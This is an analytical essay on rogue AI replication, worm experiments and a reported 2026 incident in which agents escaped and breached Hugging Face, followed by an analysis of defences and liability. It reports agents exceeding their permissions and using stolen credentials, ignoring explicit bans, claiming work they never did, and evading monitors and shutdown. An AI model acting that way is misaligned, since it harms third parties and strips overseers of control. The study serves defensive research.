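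In 2024, METR analysed rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control gather resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. Agents could earn money from online fraud and buy chips through front companies or from ordinary shops. To avoid shutdown, they could spread over many small, hidden groups of machines, each of which the police would have to find separately.

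METR's researchers disagreed about how much weight to give the scenario. The case for worrying less is that, although crime may be hard to stop, it is easier to stop rogue agents from paying for large amounts of computing power, and a larger population of agents leaves more traces. They would also be competing with companies that own far more chips. The case for worrying more is that keeping every chip away from rogue agents would take extreme measures in every country, and one country with lax rules could undo those measures. Both can be true, since governments might keep rogue agents to a tiny share of the world's computing power and still fail to get rid of them.

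The lack of a decisive barrier is also little evidence about the combined effect of several weak ones. Their combined effect depends on how quickly an agent can copy itself and how long each copy survives, and researchers have measured copying far better than survival.

### Tests of the ability to replicate

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divided replication into four abilities: obtaining model weights, obtaining resources, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. Its 20 groups of tasks ranged from opening a cloud account to building a network of machines that take orders from one another. It simulated cloud companies and payment services where possible.

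The institute tested seven leading models. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on nine when given the hardest versions. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. That may be good enough for renting a server, where a failed attempt has little consequence, but an identity check could flag an applicant long before the tenth forgery.

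Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency, and they had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity check, which required them to produce a photograph of a face and a matching fake identity card good enough to fool a simple know-your-customer system. Models often tried to draw the card from basic shapes. UK AISI expected scores to rise substantially as image generators improved, so the failure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

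RepliBench was designed to identify models that can't replicate themselves. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, or refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, so the scores may understate what they could do. *SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark, criticises earlier experiments for often leaving out persistence and for understating the limits on computing power and money.

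Later tests have covered more of the process. In one by Palisade Research, a model had to hack into another computer and set up a copy there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models, and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that works out a new attack for each machine it reaches. It runs on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics chip. When it takes over a machine with such a chip, it installs the model there, and copies on weaker devices send their queries to that machine. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had seeded with common security flaws. On average it copied itself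 to 20.4 of them, and the longest chain of copies was seven generations. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

No AI company hosts this worm's model, so refusals, bans and limits on AI services don't affect it, and it has no bills to pay. Other outer defences do affect it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that revoking credentials, installing security updates, isolating infected machines and dividing up a network all cut off its routes. It also notes that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that the worm made no attempt to hide. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore measures spread through weak systems and doesn't show how long a copy would last with a security team looking for it.

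Two Anthropic researchers asked whether a worm could run on even less computing power. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports a speed of less than half a token (roughly a word or part of one) per second. At that rate it would produce at most 43,000 tokens a day.

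In a separate experiment, Zhou and Freeman planted a worm on one of eight simulated devices and instructed it to spread to the rest. Among open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed every step. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

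Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The testing software launched the agents, their instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. He is right that the experiment doesn't demonstrate an outbreak. But ordinary criminals have already managed the step it skipped, getting into the devices. Stanciuc notes that the Kimwolf botnet (a network of hijacked machines) infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes like those in the test.

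Such a worm would be hard to eradicate but would have little computing power. All of Kimwolf's devices together would provide about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny amount for an AI company.

### When copies multiply

Whether a population grows depends on the average number of successors each copy leaves:

successors per copy = mean survival time ÷ mean time to make a new copy

The population of agents grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before outsiders remove it, and declines if each makes fewer than one. Suppose a copy takes an average of 10 days to make another. If outsiders remove copies after an average of 8 days, each leaves 0.8 successors and the population declines. If removal takes 20 days, each leaves 2 and the population grows.

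These figures are averages, and individual copies vary. If every copy needed exactly 10 days to reproduce and every removal came on day 8, there would be no successors. The 0.8 comes from copies that last longer than average or reproduce sooner.

The table assumes constant daily chances of copying and removal. If the mean copying time is C days and the mean survival time is L days, a population of 100 becomes about 100 × e^((1/C − 1/L)t) after t days.

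| Days to make a copy | Days until removal | Successors per copy | 100 copies become, after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | About 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | About 14,800 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | About 100 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.4 | Fewer than 1 |

Friction can slow an agent's copying or shorten the time each copy survives. A customer check that doubles the time needed to rent a new server reduces the number of successors as much as a takedown team that works twice as fast. Delay is therefore more useful against copying than against a single theft, which can still succeed a week later.

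Several slow controls can also combine to stop a population of agents from growing. Suppose a host closes an agent's account after 30 days on average, somebody revokes its stolen AI key after 20, and the owner of a hijacked machine it depends on wipes it after 60. If losing any one of these ends the copy, the daily risks add: 1/30 + 1/20 + 1/60 = 1/10, so the copy lasts 10 days on average. If each copy takes 10 days on average to make another, the population only just replaces itself. Without the key revocation, copies would last 20 days and the population would grow. An agent can weaken this effect by holding spares, such as a second key, so that losing one doesn't end the copy.

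A population above the threshold can still die out. With 2 successors on average and the same assumptions, a line that starts from one copy has an even chance of dying out, because that copy may disappear before it reproduces. If the line starts from five copies, the chance is only 1 in 32. Catching an escape while there are only one or two copies therefore helps far more than catching the same number later. A declining population can also do harm, since at 0.8 successors each, 100 copies would produce about 400 more before the last one disappeared.

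### Mass takedowns, and copies that learn

The formula treats removals as independent events, but often they aren't. If every copy uses the same stolen key or the same cloud company, one decision ends them all, however long they have survived. A careful agent would spread its copies over many providers, but then it would have to pass each provider's checks.

Defenders can create the same effect by acting together. In the example with 2 successors, the population grows by about 5% a day. If a takedown removed 99% of the copies in one day, the population would take about 92 days to regain its former size. If it removed 90%, recovery would take about 46 days. Defenders would have to repeat the takedown at least that often, or use the time to make copying slower or removal faster. Acting on the same day also prevents surviving copies from replacing the lost ones between removals, and gives them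 less warning.

Warnings matter because copies might learn from removals. Suppose the declining population again starts with copies that survive 8 days, but each generation lasts 10% longer than the one before because it avoids an earlier mistake. The first 100 copies leave 80 successors, and the next two generations have about 70 and 68. The generation after that has 73, and the population keeps growing from then on.

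There is some evidence of such learning, though it concerns installation rather than survival. Nolan reports that small models in the Anthropic experiments could leave notes for later copies. The first generation completed the setup task 45% of the time, and the best later generation completed it 84% of the time. If an agent spends its copying time on repeated attempts at setup, that improvement would cut the time per copy from 10 days to about 5.4. An agent that still survived 8 days would then leave about 1.5 successors instead of 0.8, so the population would grow rather than shrink.

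A removed copy can pass on a lesson only if it has recorded what happened somewhere other copies can read. A platform that finds those records can delete them and learn which machines have been reading them. A host that has removed one copy also knows what files and traffic to look for in the next.

### How long would a copy last?

The copying times in these examples are invented, and estimates for real agents are rough. Stanciuc says a worm on household devices would take a day or more to make each copy. If it took one day, defenders would need to remove copies in less than a day on average. Few owners of a TV box would notice by then. Zhou and Freeman's work points to internet providers instead, which could detect large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate and quarantine the affected customers. No provider has yet tried this against an AI worm.

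The best evidence on survival comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report on agents inside AI companies. According to METR's summary of the findings in its *Progress Report* (2026), those agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or make one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. He disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, although METR says they would have caught him almost immediately if they had been reading his notes the way they read a model's reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours, he estimated that a model taking enough actions to achieve anything serious would be discovered within a few days, or at most weeks. It would have to keep its credentials working, make backups, and avoid contradictions between cloud logs, bills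 and its own transcripts. When Rein gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading its monitoring, the models could barely tell them apart.

His range spans the threshold. At one copy every 10 days, an agent that survived four days would leave 0.4 successors, and one that survived three weeks would leave 2.1. The estimate applies to a company that owns the computers, holds the records and has a strong reason to look. Outside such a company, the records belong to dozens of companies, and it may be that none of them knows there is anything to investigate. An agent might therefore last longer there, but it would also have to find its own money and machines. Rein's estimate dates from early 2026, and newer models may be harder to catch.

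### Being able to replicate and being inclined to

Most of these tests measured what models can do when told to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure whether 21 models would copy themselves too much without being told to. In one task, an agent managed an online service on a cluster of machines and had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. Starting more copies of itself was a sensible solution, and the researchers counted how often, over ten trials, each model started more than the task required.

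Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b, an open-weight model from Alibaba, both replicated in every trial, so a test of ability alone would have scored them the same. But Claude started two new copies per trial and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen exceeded it every time, averaging 6.6 copies. Across the study, more than half of the models showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

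That description is too strong for this task. An agent could start another copy with one standard command, on machines it had permission to manage. Starting six copies when two would be enough is wasteful, but a nervous human engineer might do the same, and it doesn't show that the model was trying to survive or escape.

In a variation on the task, the models were ordered not to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating entirely, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from replicating in 90% of trials to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial, and Qwen3-32b in 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore ignored an explicit ban even though it had made no excess copies, but the ban conflicted with its main job. Adding a threat of shutdown to this task made none of the four models that Zhang and colleagues compared more likely to replicate, although they warn that threats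 to an agent's survival can trigger aggressive copying.

Evidence from real use suggests agents take resources mainly to finish their work. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their instructions or deceived people, but it knew of none, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, described by Alibaba-linked researchers, that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. An agent like that could acquire money and computing power without planning to copy itself. It might also stop once its task was over, which would make it far easier to deal with than an agent trying to keep itself running.

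An agent doesn't need its own inclination to copy itself, because a person can supply it. The Canadian-led team's worm and Anthropic's both spread because their makers built them to. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards. A person misusing an agent can also supply it with an identity and money, so fast removal matters more against such an agent than strict checks on new customers.

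## What is this layer worth alongside the other defences, and who should pay for it?

Delaying an agent on somebody else's website prevents harm only if someone uses the time to stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped, so outside defences would have had to hold them back for almost eight more days before the company intervened. The outer layer is worth more against weaker agents and people who misuse AI, and more still when it raises an alarm. But the people who could strengthen it often bear the cost while others benefit.

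### How much delay is enough?

A simple test comes from the security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*. A defence works if it holds an intruder up for longer than the defenders need to notice and respond:

P > D + R

P is the protection time, D is the time to detect the intruder, and R is the time to respond. In a later article, Schwartau applies the test to a jeweller's shop. A hammer breaks the window at once, so P is zero. The alarm takes a second and the police take two minutes, so the thieves have 121 seconds. P is also about zero for an account whose leaked password works on the first try.

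Delaying an intruder helps only after the first alarm, so *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on guarding buildings, counts delay only from the moment somebody detects the intruder. If a lock holds up a burglar for an hour, the guards can use that hour to arrive only if the burglar tripped an alarm before reaching the lock.

OpenAI's technical report and noze's summary of Hugging Face's account give dates precise enough to run the test on the July intrusion.

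| Who had to respond | Start of the clock | What the agents achieved | Time they took | Time until the response | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First command on a worker, July 11 | Administrator access to several clusters | About 7 hours | About 46 hours | About 40 hours |
| Hugging Face | First command on a worker, July 11 | Copies of private source code | About 33 hours | About 46 hours | About 13 hours |
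| OpenAI | Agents reach the internet, July 8 | Administrator access to several Hugging Face clusters | Almost 4 days | Almost 12 days | Almost 8 days |

Hugging Face failed the test by hours and OpenAI by more than a week. The OpenAI figure understates its failure, because the alert that led it to stop the tests was about a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems.

Suppose Hugging Face had revoked the 14 exposed tokens and this had delayed the agents by a full day. OpenAI would still have known nothing until July 19, and the agents would still have had administrator access by Sunday night. Hugging Face might have prevented the theft of source code by luck, because the delay would have moved it from early Monday to early Tuesday, and staff cut the agents off on Monday afternoon.

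The better an AI company monitors its agents, the more useful a day of delay from the outer layer becomes. If OpenAI's new monitoring and its 30-minute limit for checking alarms work as planned, that day would give staff time to recover from a missed alert or a slow decision.

Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's June alert came within about a day of agents taking over Artifactory, but staff let the run continue.

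Delay can help even when no one is watching, if the agent has a deadline. Anthropic's Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing its second malicious package, and many of the July agents' runs stopped early on July 12. A day's delay might have pushed the break-in past that point. But an agent on hijacked machines has no such deadline unless its owners find it.

### Why failure rates don't multiply

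How much protection several imperfect defences provide together depends on whether they fail in the same circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses techniques for making AI models safe, but its arithmetic applies to any set of defences. In its example, ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and harm requires all ten to fail at once. The chance of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, but one in ten if all the safeguards fail in the same circumstances.

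The small number also assumes a single attempt. Suppose a check stops 99% of attempts, and each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face tries it once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.91%

On average seven agents would pass. Even 69 attempts would give the group an even chance.

A second check that also stops 99% of attempts adds much less protection when agents can keep what they have gained, as they often can. An agent that has to pass both checks in one go succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average, so 700 tries have only about a 7% chance of success. But if an agent that passes the first check shares its access, the others can use all their attempts on the second, and the group's chance of passing both within 700 attempts rises to about 99.3%. If agents could also keep their gains against Dung and Mai's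 ten safeguards, they would need an average of 100 attempts to pass them all, instead of ten billion. OpenAI's agents kept their gains in this way by posting stolen credentials on their message board.

Real attempts are correlated, though, which can help the defender. Agents that run on the same model tend to try the same methods, so if one fails, the next will often fail for the same reason. METR and Redwood Research attribute only about 5% of July's activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a single internal model was behind nearly all of it. If 700 attempts consist of seven methods that each get the same result 100 times, the chance of success falls from 99.9% to about 7%, so the number of distinct methods matters more than the number of attempts. noze reports that Hugging Face sorted the 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters, which is probably still far more than the number of distinct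 methods.

The same correlation helps the agents once one of them finds an attack that works. Within hours of the first malicious dataset, hundreds of other agents were using the same trick. A gap left open for an afternoon after the first success can therefore let in hundreds of intruders instead of one.

A single cause can also defeat several layers together. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all depend on one power supply. On a computer network, an administrator's key can play the same part. Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time, and there is a 2% chance that an intruder steals a key that switches off all three:

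chance that all three fail = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 2.1%

Without the key, the chance would be 0.1%, so the key accounts for almost all the risk. Adding a fourth layer that the same key can switch off lowers the chance only to 2.0%. Changing one of the three existing layers so that the key can't switch it off lowers the chance to 0.3%.

OpenAI had this problem on July 19, when agents read 956 secrets, including master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with both might have been able to tamper with the access controls and the monitoring tool. The tool worked this time, raising its alert more than two and a half hours before the theft. OpenAI's report warns that models may attack the systems meant to control them.

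No key at OpenAI could switch off Hugging Face's alarms, and this independence is the best argument for relying partly on other companies. But defences within the outer layer can also fail together. An account that a real customer opened years ago has already passed the sign-up and payment checks and has a long history of normal use, so an agent that steals it gets past all of those defences at once.

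### Where should the effort go?

Many security practitioners argue for doing the basics properly. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the July intruder was new in its speed and autonomy but used familiar methods, so the remedies are also familiar: least privilege, short-lived credentials, and monitoring of machine accounts. Hugging Face's engineers broadly agree, writing in passages quoted by *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* that a capable human could have exploited the same flaws.

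On this view, an exposed credential is the easiest way into a system and the hardest to detect, because its use looks like the owner's. Removing it forces an agent to look for software flaws or guess passwords, and a defender can notice the failed attempts. Narrow permissions limit what the agent gains if it gets in.

On the SANS Institute's website, Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research there, makes a related case for decoys. Each of the agents' early probes of Hugging Face was too faint to trigger a response. An agent can't easily tell a fake credential from a real one, and if it uses the fake one, the alarm is hard for defenders to dismiss. Decoys therefore shorten D, whereas most of the outer layer only lengthens P. Lee helped write the post-mortem that recommends decoys, and he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm accordingly.

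OscarD argues against relying on many weak layers. An intelligent attacker can look for the weakest point in each one, and above a certain level of ability it can get past any number of them with very little extra effort. It would then be better to build one very secure layer. The July agents' behaviour fits this argument, since they switched to new channels when Hugging Face blocked the old ones.

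There is also strong evidence that changes inside an AI company can remove the reason for an attack. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% that no model had solved. Taking out the impossible tasks might have removed much of the motive for breaking out. In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was testing its own remedy on the kind of task that had just gone wrong, so the figure may not hold elsewhere, but revoking 14 tokens is very unlikely to have had as large an effect.

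Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), also places the main failure inside OpenAI. He calls it "nothing short of negligence" that the company's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again.

None of these internal measures affects a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home, so the outer layer is most valuable against human misuse and weaker agents. The 2025 Schneier on Security essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI gives average criminals an outsized advantage by making rare skills widely available, while the most skilled keep an edge for now. If so, the number of moderately capable attackers will grow fastest, and those attackers depend most on easy openings. But moderately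 capable agents keep improving, which weakens this argument. OpenAI expects criminals to adopt groups of agents like its own, and a cheap agent that can find software flaws by itself will have less need for leaked keys.

The disagreement depends mostly on what an agent does when an easy route closes. It might give up, search noisily for another, or quietly find one within the hour. In the July records, agents often made noise and often switched routes, but the records can't show how the same agents would have done without the exposed credentials.

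An experiment could test how much leaked credentials help a rogue agent. Researchers would build several copies of a company's network, plant live credentials around some of them, and release the same agents against each copy, measuring how long they took to break in and how many alarms they set off. If the agents without credentials needed days longer or raised many more alarms, the practitioners would be right even about the most capable models. OscarD's argument would be stronger if those agents needed only an extra hour and raised no alarms. Repeating the test with weaker open-weight models would show whether keeping credentials from agents helps most against those models.

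OscarD is right that an organisation with limited resources has to choose between one strong defence and several weak ones. For now, that choice is less stark across organisations, because the money comes from different budgets. A storage company can revoke leaked keys faster without reducing what OpenAI spends on monitoring. The two efforts would compete only if AI companies treated the rest of the internet's defences as an excuse to do less.

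### Who bears the harm?

The owner of a leaked key often has little reason to replace it. Suppose rotating the key in the photograph app costs the programmer $200 a year in time. Leaving it in place costs her an average of $50 a year and costs other people $1,000, because intruders use her account to attack them. Rotating the key would prevent $1,050 of harm for $200, but it would leave her $150 worse off.

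The July intrusion followed the same pattern. For four days, the agents used an unnamed customer's leaked login to store attack programs and stolen data. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the company that hosted the account, beyond the use of the account itself. But Hugging Face, which had no connection with that login, had to rebuild about a third of its systems.

Platforms face a similar problem when they add checks to stop intruders. The disposable email provider that Mythos 5 used would lose customers if it asked for a phone number, and PyPI would get the benefit. Stricter checks also inconvenience honest users, who may choose a competitor. A platform has more reason to act when abuse costs it money directly. An intruder with a stolen AWS key can run up a large bill that the customer or Amazon has to pay, which may help explain why AWS restricts some leaked keys within about a minute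 while other issuers do nothing about theirs.

AI developers are in a better position to pay than most key owners or small websites, because they create part of the risk, know most about what their agents did, and have the money. Jessica Hebenstreit, another expert quoted by IANS, criticises OpenAI for not using its report to set up and fund a public working group on new defences. Developers could start more cheaply by paying for regular scans of public code and datasets, and for a service that passes the results to issuers. Marshall's scan of every public GitLab repository cost about $770. Persuading issuers to act on the results would cost more.

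### What could change the incentives

The main proposals put the cost on different people.

| Proposal | Who pays | What it might have changed in 2026 | Main drawback | Current standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers must restrict or revoke exposed keys | Issuers, and owners whose programs break | The 14 Hugging Face tokens might not have worked | Sudden outages | Voluntary under GitHub's partner programme |
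| Keys expire by default | Owners, through regular replacement | Any token older than the limit would have been useless | More routine work and some outages | Issuers can impose it themselves, as GitHub did on npm |
| AI developers must warn affected platforms | AI developers | Hugging Face might have had six weeks' warning | Developers have to find the incident first | Some AI laws require reports to governments |
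| Liability for the harm | Whoever the courts hold responsible | OpenAI would have had more reason to act on June's alert | Companies may disclose less | Unsettled for harm by autonomous agents |

Legally requiring issuers to disable exposed credentials would be the most direct way to deal with them. The law could give a large issuer an hour to restrict a reported key and 30 days to revoke it, so that the owner had time to install a new one. Small issuers would need a cheap automated way to receive reports, and could reasonably be exempt until one existed.

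Default expiry is easier to introduce because it needs neither a report nor a new law. But owners can usually opt out, and those who do will often have keys that are copied in many places and hard to replace, which are also the keys most likely to leak. Expiry also works better for keys used by programs than for passwords used by people, who tend to choose a similar password when forced to change it.

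Warnings from AI developers could have helped most in the 2026 cases, since victims rarely noticed the agents on their own. The software industry already has a custom of reporting flaws to the company that can fix them. OpenAI followed it in July, telling JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about a flaw the day after responders found that agents had taken over its server. There is no equally settled custom for telling a company that an agent has been using its customers' passwords. In the Australian case, OpenAI sent a warning four weeks after it recorded the incident.

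Existing AI laws only partly fill this gap. California's law on frontier AI, as enacted in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Neither law requires a developer to warn a company whose systems its agent has broken into. A useful rule would require the developer to warn the victim directly within a day or two and list the accounts, keys and times involved, so the victim could check them.

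If the deadline for warning others starts at discovery, developers also have a reason not to look. OpenAI may not have known for weeks that its agents had used Hugging Face tokens in May, so a duty to warn would have achieved little without a duty to search its own records. Such searches are expensive and would sometimes reveal confidential work or customers' data, but it seems fair to require them for agents that a developer runs itself and connects to the internet.

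Liability is the least settled remedy. In August Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the incident with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in that case, while OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. This is a strong objection, because the act's main hacking offences require intentional access without permission, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

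A civil claim for negligence would need proof that a company failed to take reasonable care and caused harm, but not proof of intent. Williams's remark about negligence is an expert's opinion of OpenAI's security, and a court might disagree. Lee lists liability and disclosure deadlines among the questions the incident left open.

It would make more sense to hold AI developers liable than the owners of leaked keys. A hobbyist who pasted a token into a public file could not pay for a third of Hugging Face's systems, and could not have foreseen what would happen to the token. A developer can foresee that agents trained to be persistent will try other people's passwords, and it can insure itself against the cost. But developers who faced liability might disclose less. OpenAI's 37-page report is the best record of how its agents used stolen credentials, and a company that expected to be sued over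 its contents might not have published it. Lower damages for developers that warn victims promptly and publish their findings would reduce that risk.

Liability also requires a defendant who can pay. When an anonymous person runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines, the victim may have nobody to sue and no developer to send a warning. Key expiry and revocation would still work, because they don't depend on knowing who is using the key.
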